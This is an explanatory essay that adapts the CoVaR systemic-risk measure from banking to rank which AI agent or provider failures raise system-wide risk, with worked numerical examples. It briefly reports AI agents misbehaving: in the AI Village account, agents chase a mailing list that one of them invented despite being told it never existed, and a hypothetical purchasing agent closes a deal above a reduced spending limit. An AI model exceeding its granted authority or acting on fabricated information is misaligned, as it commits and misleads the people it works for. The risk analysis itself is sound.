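# CoVaR and Cascading Failures among AI Agents: Ranking Which Failure Raises System Risk Most

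## What CoVaR measures and what it would mean for AI agents

CoVaR measures systemic risk, the risk that trouble at one member of a system coincides with heavy losses across the whole system. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2008) proposed it in *CoVaR* for banks and other financial firms. It estimates how much the financial system could lose in a bad week, given that one particular firm is in distress. For AI, a similar measure would estimate how bad a day could be for everyone connected to a deployment, given that the deployment fails that day, and would show which deployment's failure is worst.

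An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions, such as calling software tools or instructing other agents. A deployment is one installation of an AI system doing a job for one organisation, such as a claims assistant at an insurer. A provider is a supplier that several deployments depend on, such as a model company or a cloud service.

Nobody appears to have published a CoVaR ranking of deployed AI agents, but the nearest work uses parts of the idea. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers in the US Federal Reserve system, borrow the approach of defining a bad state and measuring exposure to it instead of predicting which agent will fail. They apply it to a fleet of agents as a whole, with illustrative numbers. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares individual agents in simulations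 and finds that a small subset typically drives the extreme events. However, it starts from the extreme event and works back to the agents, whereas CoVaR starts from a member's distress.

### From value at risk to CoVaR

Take ten days in the life of a network and count the deployments that were down on each. Sorted from best day to worst, the counts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 20. Value at risk (VaR) at 90% is the loss that nine days in ten do not exceed, which here is 5. Written out, with X for the loss and q for the chosen level:

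Pr(X ≤ VaR_q) = q

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases. The worst 10% of ten days is one day, so the 90% ES is that day's loss, 20. At 80%, the VaR is 3 and the ES is 12.5, the average of 5 and 20. If the worst day had taken down 200 deployments, the 90% VaR would still be 5, but the 90% ES would be 200.

VaR was the risk measure that financial firms used most, and each firm computed it for its own losses. Adrian and Brunnermeier objected that a supervisor who relies on such figures sees each firm in isolation. They plotted the VaR of large US financial firms at the end of 2006 against their proposed measure and found only a weak link. So a firm could look fairly safe alone even if its distress coincided with large losses elsewhere. Some firms are so big and connected that their losses spill over. Others are small but hold similar positions and get into trouble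 together, which makes them "systemic as a herd".

The "Co" in CoVaR stands for conditional. CoVaR is the system's VaR computed only over the cases in which some stated event C has happened to member i:

Pr(system loss ≤ CoVaR_q, given C) = q

ΔCoVaR then compares distress with normality:

ΔCoVaR_q = CoVaR_q (i in distress) − CoVaR_q (i in its median state)

In the 2016 American Economic Review version of *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier define "distress" as a loss equal to the firm's own VaR at level q. The median state is a week when the firm's loss is at its median. They estimate all of this from share prices. Because the losses are percentages, they also multiply ΔCoVaR by the firm's size to get a dollar figure, which lets them compare large and small banks.

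Suppose deployment A worked normally on the ten days above and was down on ten other days, when the counts were 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 40. The 90% CoVaR is 15 with A down and 5 on normal days, so A's ΔCoVaR is 10. Suppose deployment B has the same counts on its normal days, but counts of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 200 on the ten days it was down. B's ΔCoVaR is 9 − 5 = 4, so A ranks as more dangerous than B by this measure.

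Co-expected shortfall (CoES), the expected system loss given that the loss exceeds CoVaR, reverses that order. ΔCoES is again the difference between the distressed and the normal state, which is 40 − 20 = 20 for A and 200 − 20 = 180 for B. It is hard to know which ranking to believe. Adrian and Brunnermeier grant that expected shortfall has advantages over VaR, which ignores how losses are spread within the tail. But they call the objection mostly theoretical, because so few observations lie in the tail that nobody can estimate its shape well. B's lead rests on one day, but that day may be exactly what someone worried about cascading failures wants the ranking to pick up.

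### Who endangers the system and who is exposed to it

ΔCoVaR is directional. Looking at the system's loss given one member's distress helps identify which members endanger the system. Reversing the condition, to look at a member's loss given the system's distress, helps identify which members would suffer. Adrian and Brunnermeier call this reversed measure exposure ΔCoVaR, the increase in a firm's own value at risk in the event of a financial crisis.

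Two well-known measures, like exposure ΔCoVaR, describe how a firm fares when the whole system is in distress. Marginal expected shortfall is a firm's average loss on the market's worst days. SRISK is the capital a firm would lack if the market came under stress. Both can help identify which firms need protection, but they don't rank firms by how much their failure would raise system risk.

Adrian and Brunnermeier use a venture capital firm to show how much ΔCoVaR can depend on the direction of conditioning. The firm will probably do badly in a financial crisis, so its exposure ΔCoVaR is high. But its returns are noisy, and it often does badly for reasons unrelated to other firms. Its distress is therefore weak evidence about the state of the system, and its ΔCoVaR is low.

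Suppose fifty AI deployments run on one provider, and an outage takes all fifty down on one day in every hundred. Forty-nine of them never fail otherwise, but the fiftieth, a badly maintained booking assistant, also fails by itself on 24 other days. The assistant is always down when the provider is, so its exposure is as high as it can be. Yet its 90% ΔCoVaR is only 1, because on 24 of its 25 days down it is the only deployment that fails. The provider's ΔCoVaR is 49, because the 90% loss is 50 deployments when the provider is out and 1 when it is up, due to the assistant's own failures. The forty-nine reliable deployments also score 49, though none of them causes another to fail, because ΔCoVaR measures association, not causation.

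An organisation deciding whether to pay for a backup wants to know its exposure, while a regulator with few inspectors wants to know how much the system's risk rises when each member is in distress. Adrian and Brunnermeier's network ΔCoVaR leaves the system out and conditions the loss of one member on the distress of another. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does something close to this for agents that must reach agreement. It computes the tail risk of each remaining agent given that a certain group has already failed, which is again a measure of exposure.

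SRISK is the hardest of these measures to apply to AI agents, because agents have nothing that works like a bank's capital. Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital can absorb a loss because both are measured in money and because later income can make up the loss, and that neither is true of leaked medical records. They replace capital with containment, the amount of harm that the controls around an agent can prevent or reverse, and subtract it from the harm that the agent could do in a given state of stress. They allow this subtraction only for reversible harm. A shortfall of containment on the worst days would be a rough counterpart to SRISK.

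### From banks to AI agents

Applying ΔCoVaR to AI requires deciding what counts as a member, what counts as distress, how to measure the system's loss, and over what period.

The member can be an agent, a deployment or a provider, since Adrian and Brunnermeier allow CoVaR to be conditioned on a single firm or a set of firms. The choice determines how the ranking can be used. An insurer that ranks the agents in its claims pipeline learns whose output to check twice. Ranking deployments compares organisations, and ranking providers shows where a second supplier would help most. Scores also depend on how a system is divided into members. If a company splits one assistant into five agents, it has five members instead of one, each perhaps with a smaller score. Adrian and Brunnermeier meet the same problem in investment funds that follow several strategies. They suggest computing ΔCoVaR for each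 strategy and adding up the dollar amounts, so that a merger or a spin-off does not change the total.

Distress might be an outage, a wrong output or a harmful action, and the same agent can be harmless in one respect and dangerous in another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. Its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. An outage would only have delayed the purchase. The unauthorised deal, which would not appear in a record of outages, commits the company, and the supplier may already be shipping goods and hiring subcontractors by the time anybody notices.

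Adrian and Brunnermeier deliberately condition on an event that is equally likely for every firm. If they conditioned on a fixed percentage loss, a cautious bank could look worse than a reckless one, because that loss would be a far more extreme event for the cautious bank. Outages are not equally likely for every agent. Suppose a payments agent goes down one day in two thousand and a hobbyist's calendar agent one day in ten. The worst 1% of the payments agent's days are mostly days of slow responses, while the worst 1% of the calendar agent's days are all outages, so conditioning on the worst 1% would compare a slowdown with an outage. Conditioning on "agent A is down" compares outages with outages, as the opening question requires, but the resulting score leaves out how often each agent fails. Somebody deciding where to spend money on reliability would need that frequency as well.

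CoVaR needs the system's loss as a single number. Counting the deployments that are down would give a recipe bot the same weight as a hospital's triage assistant, so a provider with a thousand hobby projects would rank above one that serves thirty banks. Counting money would probably reverse that order. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, hold that systemic risk always depends on the domain and that an effect has to be judged against the purpose of the whole system of people and machines. Nagaraj and Lee go further and measure each kind of harm on its own scale, with no fixed rate for converting a privacy breach into a financial loss. That approach would require a separate ΔCoVaR for each kind of harm, and the resulting rankings could differ.

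Whoever ranks the failures must also decide which agents belong to the system. Reid and colleagues point out that a company may believe it controls every agent in its customer service, but when a customer uses an agent to contact the company, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern.

The measurement period matters because damage arrives at different speeds. Darius and colleagues compare a power network with a gas network under the same kind of computer attack. The power network can collapse almost at once, while the gas network can keep supplying gas already in its pipes. If the pipes run empty on the third day, a one-day window would make the gas operator look much safer than it is. Conversely, a loss that builds up and reverses within an hour may barely show in end-of-day figures.

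### Four routes to joint failure

ΔCoVaR is high whenever a member's distress and the system's losses occur together, whatever the cause. Adrian and Brunnermeier say that in banking it captures both spillovers from one firm to another and exposure to the same outside forces. They consider indirect spillovers more important than those through direct contracts. In an indirect spillover, a bank sells assets in a hurry, the price falls, and everyone else who holds those assets loses too. AI deployments can fail together in at least four ways, each with a different remedy.

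The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents share a group chat and work towards a goal. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event in San Francisco. One, OpenAI's o3, referred to a non-existent mailing list of 93 people and told another, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. *Season 2 Recap*, by AI Digest, which runs the experiment, recounts that all four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Reid and colleagues estimate that each agent spent more than eight hours on this, or over thirty agent-hours in all. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from different companies. No agent went down, so a measure of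 system loss that counts outages would be zero.

Deployments that never exchange a message can still make the same mistake if they run on the same model. The evidence comes from a study, not an incident. Kim and colleagues, as reported by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over three wrong options, the figure would be about 33%. These were different models, and two deployments of one model with similar instructions would presumably agree more often. If an organisation runs three agents and takes the majority answer, the second and third votes therefore add less safety than they seem to.

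*Shared infrastructure.* On 20 December 2025 a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and mobile phone networks, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) attributes the danger to cars losing contact with the people who assist them remotely. Waymo's own account, *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), emphasizes a backlog of requests for confirmation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such lights that Saturday, but occasionally a car asks for confirmation before it proceeds. So many cars asked at once that answers were delayed, which added to the congestion. The cars shared the traffic lights, the phone network and the confirmation service, and any of these could be the "member" whose failure CoVaR conditions on. Some taxis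 also blocked other taxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, observes that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars before others, which is difficult for an operator that treats each car as independent. Adrian and Brunnermeier made a similar complaint about supervising banks one at a time.

Agents can also do damage by reacting similarly to the same event, even when there is no fault in the agents or in what they share. The 2010 Flash Crash temporarily wiped about a trillion dollars off US share prices, and Reid and colleagues cite algorithmic trading, which did not use language models, as one contributor. They expect that the pattern could reach ordinary shopping. One energy seller's small price cut might attract a rush of customers' agents, the seller would then raise its price, and the agents would all move to the next-cheapest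 seller. Waymo's blackout is partly an example too. Each car that asked for confirmation was following a sensible rule, but a backlog formed because many cars did so in the same few hours.

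## What the mathematics of conditional risk implies for ranking agents

An agent's ΔCoVaR depends on how its losses move with the system's losses. If both follow a normal distribution, ΔCoVaR reduces to a short formula that shows which features of an agent affect its rank.

### Normal losses give a ranking by correlation

Let X be the member's daily loss and Y the system's. Their averages are μ_X and μ_Y, their standard deviations are σ_X and σ_Y, and the correlation between them is ρ. If X and Y are jointly normal, Y splits into a part that moves with X and a part that does not:

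Y = μ_Y + σ_Y [ρ (X − μ_X)/σ_X + √(1 − ρ²) Z]

Here Z is a standard normal variable independent of X. Write z_q for the standard normal quantile, which is 1.28 at 90% and 2.33 at 99%. A member in distress has a loss equal to its own VaR, which is μ_X + σ_X z_q, so the fraction (X − μ_X)/σ_X equals z_q. On a median day the fraction is 0. The system's VaR in the two states is therefore:

CoVaR_q (distress) = μ_Y + σ_Y [ρ z_q + √(1 − ρ²) z_q]

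CoVaR_q (median) = μ_Y + σ_Y √(1 − ρ²) z_q

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

ΔCoVaR_q = z_q σ_Y ρ

Mainik and Schaanning (2012) reach the same result in *On dependence consistency of CoVaR and some other systemic risk measures*. Adrian and Brunnermeier write it with a minus sign, which fits an older convention where q is a small number such as 1% and its quantile is negative.

The member's own volatility, σ_X, cancels out because a more volatile agent has worse bad days, but each unit of its loss goes with a proportionally smaller loss for the system. Since z_q and σ_Y are the same for every member, ranking by ΔCoVaR is the same as ranking by correlation. If the number of deployments down has a standard deviation of 10, an agent with a correlation of 0.5 has a 99% ΔCoVaR of 2.33 × 10 × 0.5, or about 11.6 deployments, whether it loses a hundred pounds or a million on a bad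 day.

Reversing the condition gives an exposure ΔCoVaR of z_q σ_X ρ, which does depend on the member's volatility, σ_X. This explains the venture capital firm's scores, because its noisy returns lower ρ but raise σ_X.

Mainik and Schaanning conclude that ΔCoVaR is superfluous when losses are normally distributed, because it then carries the same information as the correlation. Anyone who believes that AI losses are roughly normal can therefore compute correlations instead. The case for CoVaR has to rest on losses that are not normal, and the losses of an agent that either works or fails are far from normal.

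### Thousands of copies of one model

Suppose a company replaces one large assistant with ten thousand identical copies that each do a ten-thousandth of the work and always fail together. Each copy's loss is the original loss divided by ten thousand. Dividing a variable by a constant does not change its correlations, so every copy has the same ΔCoVaR as the original assistant.

Adrian and Brunnermeier call this the clone property and consider it desirable, because a risk measure should score each member of a herd as part of the herd, "even in the absence of a direct causal link".

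For AI, this means ten thousand deployments of a popular model could tie near the top of the list. An inspector with time for fifty visits would learn that the model matters, but not which fifty deployments to visit. Multiplying each score by the deployment's size, as Adrian and Brunnermeier do for dollar figures, breaks the ties. But it also gives each copy only a ten-thousandth of the dollar score the model would have as a single member, so all the copies could fall to the bottom of the list. It seems better to list the model once and rank it against other models and providers.

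Real deployments are imperfect clones because each has its own instructions, tools and data. Suppose each copy's loss is the sum of a shared part and an independent private part, and there are so many copies that the system's loss is essentially the shared part. If the two parts are equally variable, the correlation between a copy's loss and the system's is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the private part has three times the standard deviation of the shared part, the correlation is 0.32. Greater variation in a copy's private losses therefore lowers its score, as it did for the booking assistant.

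Nagaraj and Lee study the same fleet as a whole. As it grows, independent failures average out, but a fault in the shared model does not. If such a fault stops every copy on 1% of days, the 99% expected shortfall is the entire fleet, whether it has ten copies or ten thousand. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result and conclude that adding more agents built on the same model cannot lower the floor that the shared fault sets on risk. Only preventing the fault or cutting the shared dependence can. They also show that even without a shared supplier, deference among agents can become a common factor if it increases under stress.

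### Observing a failure and causing one

Adrian and Brunnermeier state that ΔCoVaR is not causal and that causal statements require a specific model. ΔCoVaR picks up common exposures, and it can miss spillovers because other firms act to reduce them. For example, if every customer of an unreliable provider has arranged a backup, the provider's outages will coincide with small losses, and its score will partly reflect the customers' precautions.

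"CoVaR" gives an example with two groups of firms. A shock to one group spills over to the other, which passes part of it back, and so on. If each group passes on half of what it receives, an initial loss of 1 in the first group grows to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.33. When the shocks are normally distributed, the first group's ΔCoVaR depends on a covariance with two terms, one for its own shocks reaching the second group and one for the second group's shocks reaching it. Either term alone can produce a high score. So an agent at the end of a pipeline would get the highest possible score if its losses had a correlation of 1 with everyone else's, even if nobody used its output.

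An example with eleven deployments shows how much this can matter. A hub, H, fails on 1% of days, and D1 to D4 fail with it because they need its output. C1 to C6 exchange no data, but they all run on one provider, which has an outage on 1% of days. Each C also fails alone with probability 1% a day. All these causes are independent, and the system loss is the number of deployments down.

C1 is down with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%. Given that C1 is down, the chance of a provider outage is 0.01/0.0199 = 50.3%. An outage takes down all six Cs, so the loss is at least 6 on slightly more than half of the days when C1 is down. The loss exceeds 6 on only about 0.5% of those days, mostly when H fails during an outage. The 90% CoVaR is therefore 6.

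When H is down, five deployments are down. The loss stays at 5 only if the provider stays up and none of the six Cs fails alone, which has a probability of 0.99⁷ = 93.2%. The 90% CoVaR is therefore 5.

The median state of an up-or-down member is "up". On 94.1% of the days when C1 is up, every other member is up too, and for H the figure is 93.2%. Both 90% baselines are therefore 0, and the ΔCoVaRs are 6 for C1 and 5 for H. By symmetry the other Cs also score 6, so all six Cs outrank the hub. D1 to D4 tie with H at 5 because each is down exactly when H is.

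An intervention, which means making one member fail on purpose and leaving the rest alone, gives a different ranking. Switching off H takes down five deployments, compared with one for C1.

| Member | 90% CoVaR, given that it is down | 90% loss if someone switches it off | Expected loss, given that it is down | 90% CoES, given that it is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of C1–C6 | 6 | 1 | 3.59 | 6.25 |
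| H | 5 | 5 | 5.12 | 6.19 |
| Each of D1–D4 | 5 | 1 | 5.12 | 6.19 |
| Provider | 6 | 6 | 6.05 | 6.50 |

H ranks ahead of C1 by expected loss. When C1 is down, the average loss is 0.503 × 6 for outage days, plus 0.497 × 1.05 for other days, plus 0.05 for the chance that H fails too, or 3.59. When H is down, the average loss is 5 plus 6 × 0.0199 for the C agents, or 5.12. But averaging doesn't make the measure causal, since D1 still ties with H.

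C1 and H have almost the same CoES in the table, which follows Mainik and Schaanning's definition and averages losses over exactly the worst tenth of cases. Averaging only losses strictly above CoVaR, as Adrian and Brunnermeier's wording suggests, would give 10.82 for C1 and 6.76 for H. The two definitions agree when losses vary smoothly, but anyone who measures losses by counting deployments has to choose between them.

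The right column to use depends on the decision. Conditioning is correct for an operations team that sees C1 fail and wants to know how bad the day could get. Given that failure, the chance of a provider outage is 50.3%. A regulator deciding which deployment to make more robust needs the effect of an intervention instead. Making C1 perfectly robust would save one deployment on the days when C1 would have failed, while doing the same for H would save five on the days when H would have failed. A tax proportional to ΔCoVaR would nevertheless charge C1 more than H. Adrian and Brunnermeier advise against using the measure to set taxes or as an explicit target for regulators.

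Adding the provider as a member removes the contradiction at the top of the list. Its score is 6 whether someone observes an outage or causes one, because nothing else in the example can bring the provider down. H's two scores agree for the same reason. This works only if the analyst knows that the provider exists and who depends on it. If that link were hidden, the Cs would look like the most dangerous members. Real providers also have suppliers, such as cloud services and power companies, and a provider that goes down whenever its cloud does is in the same position as C1. Researchers can estimate the intervention column directly by making one member fail in an experiment.

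### Small changes can reorder the list

The C deployments outrank H at the 90% level, but all eleven deployments tie at the 95% level. The CoVaR with C1 down is still 6, and the CoVaR with H down rises to 6 because one of the Cs is also down often enough to raise the 95th percentile. Both baselines rise from 0 to 1, so every deployment has a ΔCoVaR of 5.

Up-or-down failures cause such jumps because the loss can take only a few values. In this example, losses on days when C1 is down cluster at 1 and 6, with few in between. A quantile has to be one of the possible values, so a slight change in the probabilities can move it from one cluster to the other.

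Suppose C1 becomes less reliable and nothing else changes. If it fails alone on 10% of days, the chance of a provider outage given that C1 is down is 9.2%. Including the days when H fails, the chance of losing at least six deployments is just over 10%, so C1's 90% ΔCoVaR is still 6. If C1 fails alone on 11% of days, the chance of losing at least six falls below 10% and ΔCoVaR drops to 2. The expected loss given that C1 is down falls only from 1.55 to 1.52, and the 90% CoES falls from 6.05 to 5.79.

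So the operator of C1 could cut its score by two thirds by making its product slightly worse. CoES is much less sensitive to this kind of manipulation, which is a good reason to report it next to CoVaR.

CoES is also better suited to adding up risks from different parts of a system. Suppose banking and health care each lose 10 on 4% of days, independently. The 95% VaR is 0 for each sector, but 10 for the two together, because at least one of them suffers a loss on 7.8% of days. Adding the two VaRs would therefore give 0 and miss the risk. The expected shortfall of the total is never more than the sum of the expected shortfalls of the parts. Mainik and Schaanning show that CoES also has this property if it averages over the worst cases in the way they define. They suggest computing the system's CoES for each of several stress events and taking a weighted sum, with weights that can change as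 new information arrives. For AI, the events might be an outage at each major provider, weighted by how likely it is.

The choice of measure can matter for banks too. *Systemic Risk* (Dhaene, Laeven and Zhang, 2019) cites a comparison of US financial institutions in which common systemic risk measures gave contradictory assessments of the same types of institution.

### "Exactly this bad" or "at least this bad"

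The example conditions on "C1 is down" because the standard method, conditioning on the member's own VaR, would not work. C1 is up on 98.01% of days, so its 90% VaR is a loss of 0. The condition "C1's loss equals its VaR" would then mean that C1 is working, and "C1's loss is at least its VaR" would be true every day.

The recipe does make sense for losses that vary in size, such as error rates, delays or money. If an assistant's error rate reaches 8% or more on one day in twenty, its 95% VaR is 8%. The analyst can condition on days when the rate is exactly 8%, or on all days when it is at least 8%, including a day when it is 30%. Adrian and Brunnermeier describe the usual conditioning event as a loss at or above the VaR, but their formula for ΔCoVaR sets the loss equal to the VaR.

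Mainik and Schaanning argue strongly for "at least". If losses vary continuously, the "exactly" event has probability zero and never happens. It also picks out the mildest of all the bad outcomes. The consequences are visible in the normal case, before anyone subtracts a baseline. With an average system loss of zero, "exactly" conditioning gives:

CoVaR_q = σ_Y z_q [ρ + √(1 − ρ²)]

For σ_Y = 1 and q = 95%, CoVaR is 1.64 when the member and the system are unrelated. It rises to 2.33 when the correlation reaches 1/√2, or about 0.71, then falls back to 1.64 as the correlation approaches 1. An agent whose losses are perfectly correlated with the system's would thus get the same CoVaR as an agent with no connection to it. This happens because, when the correlation is close to 1, knowing the member's exact loss nearly determines the system's loss, so little uncertainty remains to raise the quantile.

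Subtracting the median baseline fixes this only for normal losses, where the same shrinking term appears in both states and cancels. Mainik and Schaanning also tried a t distribution with heavy tails, in which extreme losses are much more common, and a Gumbel copula, which has a different pattern of dependence. A copula describes how variables move together, separately from how each behaves alone. In both models, ΔCoVaR with "exactly" conditioning falls as dependence becomes strong, even with the median baseline.

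They also tested how often losses would exceed the estimated CoVaR. Losses should exceed a 95% CoVaR on 5% of the days when the member is in distress. They drew ten million pairs of losses from each model and counted how often this happened on all days when the member's loss was at least its VaR.

| Model | Dependence | Failures of "exactly" CoVaR | Failures of "at least" CoVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
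| Normal | ρ = 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Normal | ρ = 0.5 | 8.6% | 5.0% |
| Normal | ρ = 0.9 | 25.2% | 5.0% |
| Heavy-tailed t | ρ = 0.9 | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Gumbel, heavy tails | θ = 3 (strong) | 40.9% | 5.0% |

The "at least" version is bound to pass because its definition uses the same days as the test, so only the "exactly" column is informative. The errors in that column are largest where dependence is strongest, which is where a supervisor would most need an accurate number.

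Mainik and Schaanning support this with a theorem. If the distribution of the system's losses stays fixed and, for every pair of thresholds, the member and the system become more likely to exceed them together, then "at least" CoVaR never falls, whatever the chosen levels. This is because when large losses coincide more often, the system has a small loss on fewer of the member's bad days, so every quantile of the system's loss on those days rises or stays the same.

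Newer work largely follows this advice. *Systemic Risk Surveillance* (2026) conditions on losses at or above VaR. It also reverses the names, so that plain CoVaR treats banks as receivers of risk and "reverse CoVaR" measures the effect of a bank's distress on the market. Because the names vary, anyone borrowing a formula for AI agents should first check which direction it measures.

The theorem for "at least" conditioning covers CoVaR, but a ranking normally uses ΔCoVaR. *Making heads or tails of systemic risk measures* (2022) notes that even with this conditioning, ΔCoVaR rises reliably with dependence only under fairly strict assumptions. The baseline can move as well as the distressed value, as it did at the 95% level in the example. It would be sensible to publish both CoVaRs and not only the difference.

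### How dependence in the tail changes the answer

Correlation summarises all days, but CoVaR concerns the bad ones. Two agents can be clearly correlated and still rarely have their very worst days together. Suppose the member is having its worst day in a hundred, then in a thousand, then in a million, and consider the probability each time that the system is having an equally rare bad day. The member and the system are asymptotically dependent if this probability approaches a positive number as the days become rarer, and asymptotically independent if it approaches zero. Normal variables are asymptotically independent at any correlation below 1.

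*CoVaR under Asymptotic Independence* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2026) treats CoVaR as the system's ordinary VaR at a more extreme level. Let p be the chance of exceeding the limit, so that p = 5% corresponds to a 95% VaR. At that level, if the member and the system are independent, the member's distress changes nothing, and CoVaR is the loss that the system exceeds on one day in 20. If they move in perfect lockstep, CoVaR is the loss that the system exceeds on one day in 400, since it marks the worst 5% of the worst 5% of days.

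A number called the coefficient of tail dependence, η, locates a pair between these extremes. It is 1/2 under independence and 1 under asymptotic dependence. Leaving out a constant that depends on the model, the adjusted level for small p is:

p^(3 − 1/η)

At p = 5% and η = 0.75, this is about 0.7%, or one day in 150. An estimator that assumes asymptotic dependence sets η to 1 and therefore uses a quantile too far into the tail. Wang and colleagues say this approach fails when the pair is asymptotically independent, and they build an estimator that estimates η from the data.

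The researchers then tested 15 large US financial firms against the S&P 500 share index, which they used as a proxy for the system. For eleven firms, including JPMorgan and Citigroup, the test did not reject asymptotic independence. Failing to reject independence does not prove it, and the researchers had first filtered out the changing correlation between each firm and the index, which they acknowledge tends to weaken tail dependence. Still, the result suggests that strong tail dependence is not a safe default assumption, even for big banks and the stock market.

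Whether AI deployments are asymptotically dependent probably depends on what they share. *Measuring risk contagion in financial networks with CoVaR* (Das and Fasen-Hartmann, 2025) studies a network that links institutions to the assets they hold. Each institution's loss is a weighted sum of the losses on its assets. Asset losses are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme losses are fairly common. For AI, one could replace the institutions with deployments and the assets with providers, tools and data sources.

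They introduce an extreme CoVaR index to measure how strongly distress at one institution raises the risk of another. Roughly, if one institution has a loss that occurs with a small probability γ, the chance that the other has an equally rare loss is of the order of γ^(1/index). The table gives this chance for γ = 1/1000, leaving out the constants and slowly changing factors in the full formulas.

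| What links the two institutions | Index | Rough chance of a one-in-1,000 loss at the first, given one at the second |
|---|---|---|
| No shared asset; all assets independent | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| No shared asset; common shocks, equally frequent for every group of assets | 2 | 1 in 32 |
| No shared asset; normal-type dependence with ρ = 0.5 | 3 | 1 in 10 |
| At least one shared asset | infinite | a fixed share, however rare the loss |

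The third row uses their formula (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the largest correlation between an asset of one institution and an asset of the other. At ρ = 0.9 the index is 19, which is high but finite. The last row holds whether extreme losses on different assets coincide rarely or often. For similar tails, the index is related to the coefficient η used by Wang and colleagues by η = index/(1 + index), so an index of 1 means η = 1/2 and an infinite index means η = 1.

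The second row comes from the Marshall–Olkin model, which engineers use for machines whose parts can fail together. Each group of assets has its own random shock that hits every asset in the group. Two deployments with separate providers would still be linked if a single event, such as a regional power failure, could hit both.

The most useful result for AI is that once two institutions share an asset, the index is infinite regardless of the size of the shared holding. If this carries over to AI agents, a deployment that sends 5% of its requests to a provider would have the same kind of tail link to that provider's other customers as one that sends 95%. A map of who uses which provider would then be worth having even without figures on how much each customer uses it.

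There are two reasons for caution. The index describes the kind of link, not the size of the loss, which does depend on the weights. The theorem also requires losses to have no upper limit, so that a large enough loss on a shared asset outweighs everything else, even for an institution that holds little of it. Money lost might behave this way over a wide range, but the number of deployments down cannot exceed the number that exist. A customer with a working backup for the 5% may also lose almost nothing, however long the outage lasts.

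## Estimates for banks and tests of their rankings

The worked examples so far started from known probabilities, but for real banks researchers have to estimate them, usually from share prices, and very bad weeks are rare. Adrian and Brunnermeier used weekly data on 1,823 US financial institutions from 1971 to mid-2013. Their longest series has 2,209 weeks, so its worst 1% is 22 weeks. To read a 99% CoVaR directly from the data, they would have needed the worst 1% of those 22 weeks, which is about a fifth of a week.

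### Fitting a line to the bad weeks

Quantile regression avoids this problem by using data from every week, but it must assume a simple relationship, usually a straight line, between the bank's loss and the system's loss.

The analyst starts with two numbers for each week, the bank's loss and the system's loss. In Adrian and Brunnermeier's data, a loss is the percentage fall in the market value of a firm's shares. The system's loss is the average over all firms, weighted by market value. The analyst then fits a line that predicts the system's 99% loss from the bank's loss:

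99% system loss = a + b × (bank's loss)

This regression line should have about 1% of the points above it, rather than run through the middle of them as an ordinary one does. Bernardi, Gayraud and Petrella (2018), in *Bayesian inference for CoVaR*, set out the penalty that achieves this. At the 99% level, each percentage point of distance from the line adds 0.99 to the penalty for a week above it and 0.01 for a week below it. Raising the line reduces the penalty for weeks above it and increases the penalty for weeks below it, so the total falls until only about one week in a hundred is still above.

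Next, the analyst finds the bank's own 99% VaR and its median loss. ΔCoVaR is the slope multiplied by the gap between them:

ΔCoVaR_99 = b × (VaR_99 − VaR_50)

A bank with a slope of 0.1, a 99% VaR of 11% and a median loss of zero has a ΔCoVaR of 1.1 percentage points. These figures are close to the averages for firms in the US data, where the 99% VaR averaged 11.1% a week and ΔCoVaR 1.17 points. The system's 99% VaR averaged 4.8%.

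The straight line matters most where there is the least data. If a bank's troubles start to spread only once it has lost 30% of its value, a line fitted mostly to milder weeks will probably understate the danger.

Adrian and Brunnermeier also let the estimates change from week to week. They added seven state variables, which describe market conditions in the previous week:

- the change in the three-month Treasury yield
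- the change in the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates
- the TED spread, which is the gap between the rate banks charge each other and the Treasury bill rate
- the change in the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds
- the return on the share market
- the return on real estate shares relative to other financial shares
- the volatility of share prices

Risk was higher when volatility and the TED spread were high and after the market had fallen. The state variables alone predicted the system's 99% loss with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit) of about 40%. Adding a single bank's loss raised the average only to about 43%, so most of the predictable movement in system risk came from conditions that all the banks shared.

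Several checks supported the estimates. Leaving a bank out of the system's loss barely changed its score, even for the largest banks. For two firms with share prices back to 1926, estimates from the longer history showed slightly higher risk but had a 96% correlation with those that started in 1971. However, the 99% VaR estimates for individual firms, which feed into ΔCoVaR, passed a standard accuracy test in only 46% of cases. GARCH, which models how volatility persists over time, had a lower pass rate at 99% (20%) but a higher one at 95% (70% against 52%).

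### Predicting which banks will score high

Because a few extreme weeks can move a bank's ΔCoVaR a lot, Adrian and Brunnermeier looked for steadier characteristics that predict it. They regressed each firm's dollar ΔCoVaR on its characteristics one quarter, one year and two years earlier. Four of them predicted a higher score:

- leverage, or assets relative to equity
- maturity mismatch, or reliance on short-term debt
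- size
- a boom in the firm's valuation, measured by how many quarters in a row it had been in the top tenth by market-to-book ratio

These regressions, which also included market conditions and the firm's own VaR, explained about a quarter of the variation. For bank holding companies, where more detailed accounts were available, the share of trading assets and the share of deposits that pay no interest were particularly good predictors. Companies and households can move these deposits quickly when a bank is in trouble.

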